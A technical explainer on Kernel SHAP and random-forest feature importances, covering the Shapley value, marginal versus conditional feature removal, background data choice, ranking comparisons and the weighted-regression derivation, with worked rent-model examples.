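# Kernel SHAP and random-forest importances: how feature contributions are estimated, ranked and compared

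## Shapley values, random forests and feature rankings

Kernel SHAP estimates how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to one of the model's predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as part of a wider framework called SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"). It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Analysts often average the size of the contributions over many predictions to rank a model's inputs by importance. They then compare that ranking with an older kind, which a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) produces as a by-product of training. The two rankings are calculated differently and may not match.

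### Features, predictions and black boxes

A feature is one measured property of each case in a dataset, usually one column of a table. A model takes a case's feature values, written x, and returns a number f(x), the prediction. For example, a model of apartment rents might take floor area, distance to the city centre and whether there is a balcony, and return a monthly rent in euros. A model that sorts cases into classes returns a score or a probability for each class.

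A black-box model is one whose inner workings an analyst cannot see or cannot usefully follow. The analyst can still feed in cases and read off predictions, which is all Kernel SHAP needs. Even a fully accessible model can be a black box. Anyone can read a small decision tree from top to bottom, but Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, called a whole forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation.

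Christoph Molnar's *Methods Overview* separates local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which describe a model's behaviour over a dataset. Suppose the rent model predicts 900 euros on average and 1,050 euros for one particular flat. A local explanation divides the 150-euro difference among the features. Each share is a feature contribution, written φ, which is positive if the feature raises the prediction and negative if it lowers it. A global ranking is unsigned and orders the features by how much they matter over all the flats. If only one flat in two hundred has a private roof terrace, the terrace could make the largest contribution to that flat's prediction and still come last in the global ranking.

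Both kinds of result describe the model. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against reading contributions as causal effects without extra assumptions about how the data arose. A large contribution from the balcony does not mean that building one would raise the rent.

### The Shapley value

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe SHAP as a cooperative game, which consists of a set of players and a function v that assigns a number to every subset of players, called a coalition. The features are the players, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in coalition S are known. To compute v(S), the analyst has to fill in the unknown features, either without regard to the known values (marginal removal) or based on them (conditional removal).

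A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which v rises when the player joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It usually depends on who is already there, so no single marginal contribution can serve as the player's share. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to average them. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". With d players, the formula is

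φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is a probability. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. There are |S|! ways to order those who come before and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to order those who come after, out of d! orders in all.

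Take the flat with three features: floor area (1), distance to the centre (2) and balcony (3). Let v measure, in tens of euros, how far the expected prediction lies above the average:

- v(none) = 0
- v(1) = 6, v(2) = 3, v(3) = 0
- v(1,2) = 12, v(1,3) = 6, v(2,3) = 6
- v(1,2,3) = 15

Three features can arrive in six orders. Each row below gives what every feature adds at the moment it arrives.

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
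|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values are therefore 7.5, 6 and 1.5, or 75, 60 and 15 euros, which add up to the 150 euros. The formula gives the same values without listing the orders. For feature 1, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for {2}, 1/6 for {3} and 1/3 for {2,3}, so φ₁ = 6/3 + 9/6 + 6/6 + 9/3 = 7.5.

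Simpler rules fail on this game. Crediting each feature with what it achieves alone gives 6, 3 and 0, which leaves 6 of the 15 units unexplained. Crediting each with the drop when only that feature is removed gives 9, 9 and 3, which exceeds the total by 6 and ranks floor area equal to distance. Both rules fail because the features interact. The game is the sum of four amounts: 6 for feature 1 alone, 3 for feature 2 alone, 3 that appear only when 1 and 2 are both present, and 3 that appear only when 2 and 3 are both present. The Shapley value splits each joint amount equally between the features that produce it, so the balcony gets 1.5 although it adds nothing by itself.

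Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, list the properties that single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v of the full coalition. When v(none) is not zero, as with an average rent of 900 euros, they add up to the difference between the two.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither receive the same value.
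- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Monotonicity: if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, so is the player's value.

Machine-learning papers often use Lundberg and Lee's names, "local accuracy" for efficiency and "consistency" for monotonicity. Monotonicity matters when comparing two models. If floor area adds at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, its contribution cannot be smaller in the second.

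Shapley's proof of uniqueness used efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and additivity, which requires the values for the sum of two games to be the sums of the values for each game. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, showed that efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity are enough. Young had derived the null-player property from these three conditions in the working paper *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982). In a game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency force every player's value to be zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in the zero game, so monotonicity, applied in both directions, forces that player's value to be zero too.

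These theorems show that, for a given value function v, there is only one fair way to divide its values among the features, in this sense of fair. They don't determine which v to use. Sarpong and Commey regard that choice as often the most consequential modelling choice in the procedure. They also cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the features with high Shapley values are not the best subset to keep, so the fairness properties alone do not justify using Shapley values to select features.

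The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Three features form 8 coalitions, 20 form about a million and 30 form more than a billion. Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of coalitions and estimates all the contributions together with a linear regression, which weights the coalitions using the Shapley kernel.

### Growing a random forest

A decision tree predicts by a series of tests. Each node compares one feature with a threshold (is the floor area below 60 square metres?) and sends the case left or right, until the case reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. A forest combines hundreds of such trees. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (Biau and Scornet, 2015) describes Breiman's algorithm for growing these trees.

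For each tree, the random-forest algorithm draws a bootstrap sample by picking n rows at random with replacement from the n training rows, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. All the sampled rows start in a single node. The algorithm then picks a random subset of the features, tries every possible cut on each of them, and keeps the cut that most reduces node impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a node are. It repeats this in both new nodes, with a fresh random subset each time, and stops splitting a node once it holds fewer rows than a set minimum. In regression, each leaf predicts the average outcome of its rows, and the forest averages the predictions of its trees. In classification, the forest returns the class that most of its trees predict.

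Averaging helps only if the trees make different errors. For regression trees without overall bias, Breiman proved that a forest's expected squared error is at most ρ̄ times the average error of its trees, where ρ̄ is a weighted correlation between the errors of two trees. Forests use bootstrap samples and random feature subsets to lower ρ̄. The size of the subset made little difference to accuracy in Breiman's classification experiments, where trying one random feature per split instead of a handful changed the error rate by less than one percentage point on average.

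The number of features tried at each split can matter more for a ranking. Sutera and colleagues point out that when several features compete for each split, one that always reduces impurity slightly less than another may rarely or never be chosen, however informative it is. Default settings differ between packages. Biau and Scornet report that the R package randomForest grows 500 trees for regression by default and tries a third of the features at each split; for classification, the usual advice is to try the square root of the number of features. By default, scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor* grows 100 trees and tries every feature at every split, so the trees differ almost entirely because of the bootstrap. Two regression forests described as grown "with default settings" may therefore be rather different.

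The rows in a tree's bootstrap sample are its in-bag rows, and the rest are out-of-bag. The probability that a given row is not drawn in any of the n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 0.37 for large n, so each tree leaves out a little over a third of the data. Breiman used these rows as a built-in test set, estimating the forest's error by predicting each row with only the trees that were not trained on it. Since each prediction uses only about a third of the trees, the estimate is too high until the forest has enough trees for its error to level off.

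Breiman also used out-of-bag rows to measure feature importance. Permutation importance is the loss of predictive accuracy when a single feature's values are shuffled among the rows and all else is unchanged. A larger loss means the model relied more on that feature.

According to *MDA for random forests* (2021), the function in scikit-learn measures the error of the whole forest on a separate test set, while the R package randomForestSRC measures it on out-of-bag rows.

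A feature can rank highly in importance and still add little to a model's accuracy. On a diabetes dataset, Breiman found variable 2 the most important by far, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, whereas adding variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Variable 8 carried some of the same information as variable 2. The full forest used both, so shuffling the values of either one increased its error, but variable 8 was of little use to a model that already had variable 2.

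### Measuring how closely two rankings match

Suppose that two methods rank five features of the rent model:

| Feature | Rank by first method | Rank by second method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Distance to centre | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Building age | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Storey | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Balcony | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σδ² / (n(n² − 1)), where δ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. The squared differences here add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Kendall's tau is the number of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The two methods disagree on the order of two of the ten pairs (building age against floor area, and building age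 against distance), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both measures run from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, but they usually give different values for the same two rankings, so a rho from one study is not comparable with a tau from another.

Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top of the list, which is often the only part people read. Swapping the first two features lowers rho and tau exactly as much as swapping the last two. Top-k overlap is the share of the first k features that the two rankings have in common, regardless of order. Here it is 0 for k = 1, one half for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3, so reporting "perfect overlap in the top three" would hide that the methods rank different features first.

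Short rankings also match easily by chance. Two unrelated rankings of five features have, on average, 1.8 of their top three features in common. Of the 120 possible orderings of five features, 14 have a rho of at least 0.7 with any fixed ranking, so chance would produce a match at least as good as this one about 12% of the time.

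## What it means to remove a feature from a prediction

The Shapley formula requires a value v(S) for every coalition S, including those in which most features are unknown. A trained model cannot supply these values directly, because it requires a number for every input. For example, the rent model cannot predict a rent from floor area alone.

One way to remove features from a prediction is to train a separate model on every subset of features. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method for linear models, Shapley regression values, that does this. Most of these models, however, are not the one that made the prediction. SHAP keeps the one trained model, replaces the unknown features with values from elsewhere and averages the resulting predictions. The contributions therefore depend on where those values come from.

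### Marginal and conditional removal

Let x_S stand for the known values of the case and X_rest for the removed features, treated as random. Marginal removal defines

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

where the removed features vary as they do in the whole population. Conditional removal defines

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

where they vary only as they do among cases that share the known values. Many papers call the two rules "interventional" and "observational".

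Suppose a rent model uses floor area and number of rooms, and an analyst wants v for floor area alone in a studio of 30 square metres. Marginal removal draws the number of rooms from all flats in the data, so some of the averaged predictions are for five-room flats of 30 square metres. Conditional removal draws it only from flats of about that size. If the features were independent, the two averages would be the same. Both rules preserve the relationships among the removed features, and marginal removal breaks only those between the removed features and the known ones.

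Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation and then simplify it in two steps:

1. If the features are independent, E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] becomes E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].
2. If the model is also linear, E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] becomes f(x_S, E[X_rest]).

The first step turns conditional removal into marginal removal. The second replaces many predictions with a single prediction, made with all the removed features set to their average values. This can give the wrong result when the model is not linear. Suppose a model adds 90 euros for flats above 80 square metres, and three flats measure 50, 60 and 100 square metres. The model adds nothing for a flat of their average size, 70 square metres, but the average premium over the three flats is 30 euros.

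Standard Kernel SHAP software takes only the first step. It uses K rows called the background data. For each row, the software keeps the known values of the explained case, fills in the removed features with the row's values, and runs the model. It estimates v(S) as the average of the K predictions. The documentation of SHAP, the framework's Python library, describes this as a way to simulate "missing" values, since most models cannot handle them.

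The software therefore computes a different quantity from the one the 2017 paper defines. Some researchers consider the software wrong, while others consider the definition wrong.

### A model with a copied feature

A very small model is enough to separate the two rules. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. The model never uses x₂. For the case x₁ = x₂ = 1, the coalitions have these values:

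| Known features | v, marginal removal | v, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

Under marginal removal, x₁ contributes 0.5 whether it is included first or second, and x₂ contributes 0. Under conditional removal, knowing one feature reveals the value of the other, so whichever is included first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature contributes 0.25.

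Conditional removal thus credits a feature that the model ignores. The null-player property still holds, because it applies to the game v, and in the conditional game knowing x₂ raises v from 0.5 to 1. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes the general point that Shapley's axioms hold for v, but when v depends on the data as well as on the model, they no longer guarantee the matching properties for the model. The paper's "Dummy" axiom applies to f itself and requires a contribution of zero for any feature that f never references. Unlike conditional removal, marginal removal satisfies this axiom.

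The same example can also count against marginal removal. Because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, many different formulas give identical predictions for every case that can occur. Here are the contributions of x₁ and x₂ for four of them, again at x₁ = x₂ = 1:

| Model | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
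| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Conditional contributions depend only on predictions for cases that can occur, so they are the same in every row. Marginal contributions differ between the four formulas. In the last row they are ten times as large as the difference they explain, because they reflect what the formula returns for inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0). An auditor who needs to know which column a program reads would want the marginal contributions. For a scientist who cares only about what the data predict, the four formulas are the same model, and the marginal contributions depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write it.

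### Fidelity to the model

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with a causal argument. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into the model. Floor area and number of rooms are correlated in real homes, but an analyst can enter any combination. Setting an input by hand is an intervention, written do(X_S = x_S) in Judea Pearl's theory of causality. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], which is what marginal removal computes. The argument assumes only that a model's inputs cause its output, and requires no knowledge of what causes what among the real features. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's first approximation is the right definition, and trying to improve Kernel SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more closely is a mistake.

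Crediting unused features is also a problem in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients using Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Seven of the ten features dropped out of the model, yet conditional removal gave all seven non-zero contributions. Such a result could lead an auditor to conclude that a bank's model used a protected characteristic that the bank had deliberately left out.

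In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested the marginal and conditional rules on loan applications. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by contribution, and then replaced up to ten features with their mean values in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost certain in advance, because the marginal contribution of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), and the log-odds fall by exactly this amount when the feature is moved to its mean. The experiment still shows that the conditional ranking is a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know which inputs to change.

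The main objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Training doesn't constrain what a model predicts for a five-room flat of 30 square metres, but the contributions still include such predictions. This can also be exploited to hide discrimination. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained a model to discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that its explanations didn't reveal the discrimination. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a model can even depend on a feature whose marginal contribution is zero for every real case.

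### Fidelity to the data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the original definition, in which v(S) stands for the prediction when only the features in S are known. They use the conditional expectation for v(S) because it is the guess of that prediction with the smallest expected squared error. They regard marginal removal as a rough approximation and warn that it can give a "completely wrong answer" when features are strongly dependent.

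For a linear model with normally distributed features, the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Chen and colleagues study f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1), where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal contributions are 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlation. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ and x₁ is independent of both, knowing that x₂ = 1 changes the expected value of x₃ from 0 to ρ, and knowing that x₃ = 1 does the same for x₂. The conditional contributions are then 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. As ρ approaches 1, the contributions of x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5, despite their different coefficients.

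The choice of removal method can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model of boosted trees (trees grown one after another, each correcting the last) to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. Standard Kernel SHAP and the conditional version gave similar contributions for two features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different ones for two strongly dependent features. The researchers then sorted the features into twelve groups by correlation and added up the contributions in each. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under conditional removal lowered it most under standard Kernel SHAP.

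Conditional removal can also help when the model is only used to study something else. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by average absolute contribution. Down to each position in the list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and conditional removal gives the dropped genes some of the credit. Changing the model can have a similar effect. Elastic Net, a regression that shares its coefficients among correlated features, spread the credit even under marginal removal. Marginal contributions in a random forest likewise depend on which of several correlated features its trees happen to split on.

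Chen and colleagues also see a use for crediting features outside the model. They predicted five-year mortality among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional removal still credited body mass index, and gave the other features relatively less credit than when body mass index was left out of the explanation. They suggest that such credit could expose a model that uses permitted features as a stand-in for a forbidden one. But the credit alone cannot distinguish that model from one that uses the forbidden feature directly, which is the confusion that worries Sundararajan and Najmi.

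The experiments on both sides cannot settle this dispute, because each takes one rule's result as the truth. Janzing and colleagues compared the rules on linear models and took αᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) as the true contribution, where αᵢ is the coefficient. That is the marginal Shapley value, so marginal removal was bound to come closer. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley value as the truth. In their three-feature linear test, every conditional method beat standard Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a ten-feature test with skewed data, their best method had a mean absolute error of 0.199, against 1.182 for standard Kernel SHAP. These figures show how far apart the marginal and conditional values can be, and how well each method estimates the value it is designed for. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right rule depends on the application, which fits the evidence better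 than a general claim for either rule.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third rule, which fills in the removed features according to how they would respond if someone changed the known features in the real world. In the linear models it analyses, this gives the marginal contributions when two features are correlated only because of a common cause, and the conditional contributions when they influence each other. If only one feature influences the other, the contributions depend on which is the cause. Suppose x₂ is copied from x₁, so changing x₁ changes x₂ but not the reverse. The rule then gives x₁ all the credit for the model f = x₁, but splits the credit equally between the two features for f = x₂, because x₁ acts through x₂. The rule requires a causal diagram of the features, which analysts often lack.

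### Estimating the conditional expectation

Marginal removal needs only a sample of rows, while conditional removal needs a separate distribution of the removed features for every coalition. Chau, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *RKHS-SHAP* that conditional samples drawn for one case also cannot be reused for another, because its known values are different.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious estimate of v(S), the model's average prediction over training rows that exactly match the known values, fails for continuous features. If every value in a case is unique in the data, any single known feature matches only that row, so v(S) equals the full prediction for every coalition except the empty one. The first feature added then gets all the credit. Each feature is added first equally often, so all of them receive the same contribution, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount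 of noise to the diabetes data would make body mass index and sex equally important. Counting near matches helps, but the contributions differed between cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations.

Aas and colleagues propose four estimators, available in the R package shapr:

- The Gaussian method assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. The known values then determine the mean and covariance of the removed ones by a standard formula.
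- The copula method first transforms each feature to a normal scale, applies the same formula and transforms the results back. It suits features that are individually skewed.
- The empirical method weights each training row by exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the row's distance from the explained case on the known features. A small σ uses only the closest rows, so the estimate is noisy. A large σ lets in rows that are unlike the case.
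- The combined method uses the empirical weights when up to three features are known and one of the other two methods when more are. It did best on the skewed ten-feature data.

As the bandwidth σ grows without limit, every row gets the same weight and the empirical method becomes marginal removal. σ therefore determines where a result falls between the two removal rules. With a fixed σ, the combined method takes no longer than standard Kernel SHAP, but choosing σ from the data is slow.

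Another approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this procedure, taken from Frye and colleagues. The analyst repeatedly draws a row and a random coalition, hides the features outside the coalition, and penalises the squared difference between the second model's output and the first model's prediction for the complete row. The conditional expectation minimises this penalty on average, so a well-trained second model approximates v for all coalitions. Any errors in the second model carry over into the contributions.

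### Choosing the background data

Under marginal removal, the analyst still has to choose which rows to use as background data, and this choice can change a feature's contribution. For example, if a linear rent model adds 10 euros per square metre, the contribution of floor area for a 65-square-metre flat is 10 × (65 − average floor area in the background data). If the background is a sample of the whole city, where flats average 50 square metres, floor area contributes +150 euros. If it is a sample of a wealthy suburb, where they average 80, floor area contributes −150 euros. The model and the predicted rent are the same in both cases, but the first contribution is relative to the city and the second is relative to the suburb.

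The background data can also hide a feature's effect. If every flat in the background data has a balcony, the balcony contributes zero to the predicted rent of any flat that has one, no matter how much the model adds for a balcony.

When features interact, changing one feature's background value can shift credit to another feature. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a single background row of (0, 0), setting either feature to 1 alone leaves the prediction at 0, and the Shapley values are 0.5 each. With a background row of (1, 0), x₁ is already 1, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Because Shapley values are additive, a feature's contribution against many background rows is the average of its contributions against each row.

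Using more background rows makes the estimates more precise but takes more computation. If floor areas in the city have a standard deviation of 30 square metres, the average of 100 randomly chosen flats has a standard error of 3 square metres, and the contribution of floor area has a standard error of 30 euros. The model must run once per background row for every coalition, so explaining one flat with 2,000 coalitions and 100 rows takes 200,000 predictions. According to the SHAP documentation, anything from 1 to 1,000 rows is reasonable. SHAP's Independent masker, which performs marginal removal for tabular data, uses at most 100 by default. For the R package kernelshap, ModelOriented suggests 50 to 500 training rows, or a single row where the features have a natural "off" value, as pixels in images of handwritten digits do.

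### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature contributions. One item covers the background data or other reference, including the number of rows, and another covers the value function. They write that a study that reports "the Shapley value" of a feature without the value function has "reported an underdetermined quantity". They see a fault in leaving the background unstated or presenting one choice as the only correct one, but not in contributions changing with the background.

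The checklist also includes the exact output explained, since contributions to a probability and to its log-odds are in different units, and the definition of a feature, since a study may treat a group of related columns as one. For estimates based on sampling, it includes the sample size, the random seed and some measure of uncertainty. A study that uses conditional removal also needs to name the estimator and its bandwidth, because these can change the contributions. For a standard analysis, much of this fits in one sentence: "We used Kernel SHAP with marginal removal and 100 randomly chosen training rows as background data to explain the predicted log-odds of default."

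## How Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values from a regression

Kernel SHAP fits its regression to the values v(S), whereas the Shapley formula uses the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). If the regression includes every coalition and uses the right weights, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

### Fitting an additive explanation

Let M be the number of features. Each coalition can be written as a row of zeros and ones, z = (z₁, …, z_M), where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is not. Lundberg and Lee define an additive explanation as a function of the form

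g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M.

For the flat with a predicted rent of 1,050 euros, the Shapley values give g(z) = 900 + 75z₁ + 60z₂ + 15z₃. With no features known, g is the average rent of 900 euros, and with all three known it is 1,050 euros. The 75 is the number of euros by which g rises when this flat's floor area becomes known, not a price per square metre.

The regression chooses the φ's that bring g(z) as close as possible to v(S). Its data table has one row for each coalition, not one for each flat. The predictors are the zeros and ones, and the outcome is v(S). Since features usually interact, no additive g can match v for every coalition. The regression therefore minimises the weighted sum of squared errors,

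Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − g(z) ]²,

and a different choice of weights generally leads to different contributions.

### The Shapley kernel

The weights that lead to Shapley values are called the Shapley kernel. For a coalition of s features,

w(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty coalition (s = 0) and the full one (s = M), the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. Any error there would make the sum infinite, so g has to match v exactly at both ends:

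- φ₀ = v(none), the average prediction.
- φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M = v(all) = f(x), the prediction being explained.

The second condition is the efficiency property. Software can impose the two conditions exactly or replace the infinite weights with a large number. A demonstration in SHAP's documentation uses 10,000, and Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, uses 1,000,000. The approximation causes little error. In the rent example, a weight of 10,000 makes g wrong by about a fifth of a cent at each end.

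With four features, the remaining weights are:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The contrast grows with the number of features. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 1/10, and a coalition of five has 1/700. The 20 coalitions of one or nine features make up 2% of the 1,022 partial coalitions but carry 39% of the weight.

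Very small and very large coalitions are the most informative about single features. If only the floor area is known, v differs from the average prediction because of the floor area alone. If everything except the floor area is known, the remaining gap to the full prediction is also due to the floor area alone. A coalition of five features gives only their joint effect, so separating one feature from another takes many such coalitions. The Shapley formula also gives larger coefficients to very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, the value of a feature by itself has a coefficient of 1/10 in that feature's contribution, while the value of any five-feature coalition that includes it has a coefficient of 1/1,260.

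### Solving the three-feature game

When M = 3, every coalition of one or two features has a weight of 1/3, so ordinary least squares is enough. In the rent game, v(none) is 0 and v(all) is 15, in tens of euros. Matching these two values requires φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 15. The second condition simplifies the errors for coalitions of two features. For example, g for features 2 and 3 is φ₂ + φ₃, which equals 15 − φ₁.

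| Known features | v | g | Error, v − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | φ₁ | 6 − φ₁ |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 15 − φ₁ | φ₁ − 9 |
| 2 | 3 | φ₂ | 3 − φ₂ |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 15 − φ₂ | φ₂ − 9 |
| 3 | 0 | φ₃ | −φ₃ |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 15 − φ₃ | φ₃ − 3 |

Each contribution now appears in only two errors. The squared errors are smallest when φ₁ is halfway between 6 and 9, φ₂ halfway between 3 and 9, and φ₃ halfway between 0 and 3. This gives the Shapley values 7.5, 6 and 1.5, which add up to 15, as required.

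The midpoints add up to the right total because no amount in this game depends on all three features together. Suppose the flat gained another 3 units only when all three features were known, so that v(all) was 18. The midpoints would be 9, 7.5 and 3, which exceed 18 by 1.5 in total. Least squares would subtract 0.5 from each, leaving 8.5, 7 and 2.5. Each feature would get 1 of the 3 extra units, as it would under the Shapley formula.

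The fitted g matches v only when none or all of the features are known. For all six partial coalitions it is too high, by 1.5 or 3 units, because g adds half of each joint amount as soon as one of the two features is known, whereas v adds nothing until both are known. When only the distance to the centre is known, g gives a rent of 960 euros, but the model's average output is 930 euros. The contributions divide up one prediction correctly, but g is not a reliable substitute for the model when some features are missing.

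For more features, a computer can solve the regression in much the same way. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, use the total to eliminate the last contribution, which leaves an ordinary weighted regression with M − 1 unknowns. In their four-feature example, v is exp(−0.5z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.8z₃ − 0.2z₄) − 1, and a regression on all 14 partial coalitions gives contributions of about −0.603, 0.119, 0.945 and −0.240. These differ from the coefficients in the exponent because the exponential makes the features interact. If v were the exponent itself, g would fit every coalition perfectly and the contributions would equal the coefficients. Explaining a model's log-odds instead of its probabilities involves a similar change of scale.

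### Why it works for any number of features

The general result follows from comparing two features at a time. Suppose an analyst takes the regression's best solution and moves a tiny amount of credit from feature j to feature i. The total stays the same, so the conditions on the empty and full coalitions still hold. The move changes g only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two features. These come in pairs, T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}, where T is any coalition without i and j. The two coalitions in a pair have the same size and therefore the same weight.

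At the best solution, such a move cannot reduce the squared error, so the weighted errors on the two sides must balance:

Σ w(|T| + 1) × { [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ] − (φᵢ − φⱼ) } = 0,

where the sum runs over all T. The contributions of the features in T have cancelled out. It follows that φᵢ − φⱼ is a weighted average of v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}), the difference it makes to add i to T instead of j.

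Subtracting the Shapley formula for feature j from the one for feature i also gives an average of these differences. There, the weight of a coalition T with t features is

t! (M − t − 2)! / (M − 1)! = 1 / [ (M − 1) × C(M − 2, t) ].

The Shapley kernel weights follow the same pattern. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) gives an identity showing that w(s) is proportional to 1/C(M − 2, s − 1), the form Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) use for the kernel in *PolySHAP*. Since s = t + 1, the two sets of weights differ only by a constant factor, which does not affect a weighted average. The regression and the Shapley formula therefore give the same difference between any two features' contributions. They also give the same total, so every contribution is the same.

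In the rent game, adding feature 1 instead of feature 2 changes the coalition's value by 6 − 3 = 3 if the coalition is empty, and by 6 − 6 = 0 if it contains only feature 3. The average is 1.5, which equals the difference between the two features' Shapley values, 7.5 − 6.

This argument also explains the kernel's shape. There are C(M − 2, s − 1) coalitions of size s that contain i but not j, so dividing by this number gives every size the same total weight in the comparison between the two features.

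Equal weights would not give the Shapley values once there are four features. For example, if a game is worth 12 when features 1, 2 and 3 are all known and 0 otherwise, feature 4 adds nothing to any coalition, and the Shapley values are 4, 4, 4 and 0. A regression with equal weights and the same constraints on the empty and full coalitions gives 3.75, 3.75, 3.75 and 0.75. The 0.75 violates the null-player property, which requires a feature that adds nothing to get 0.

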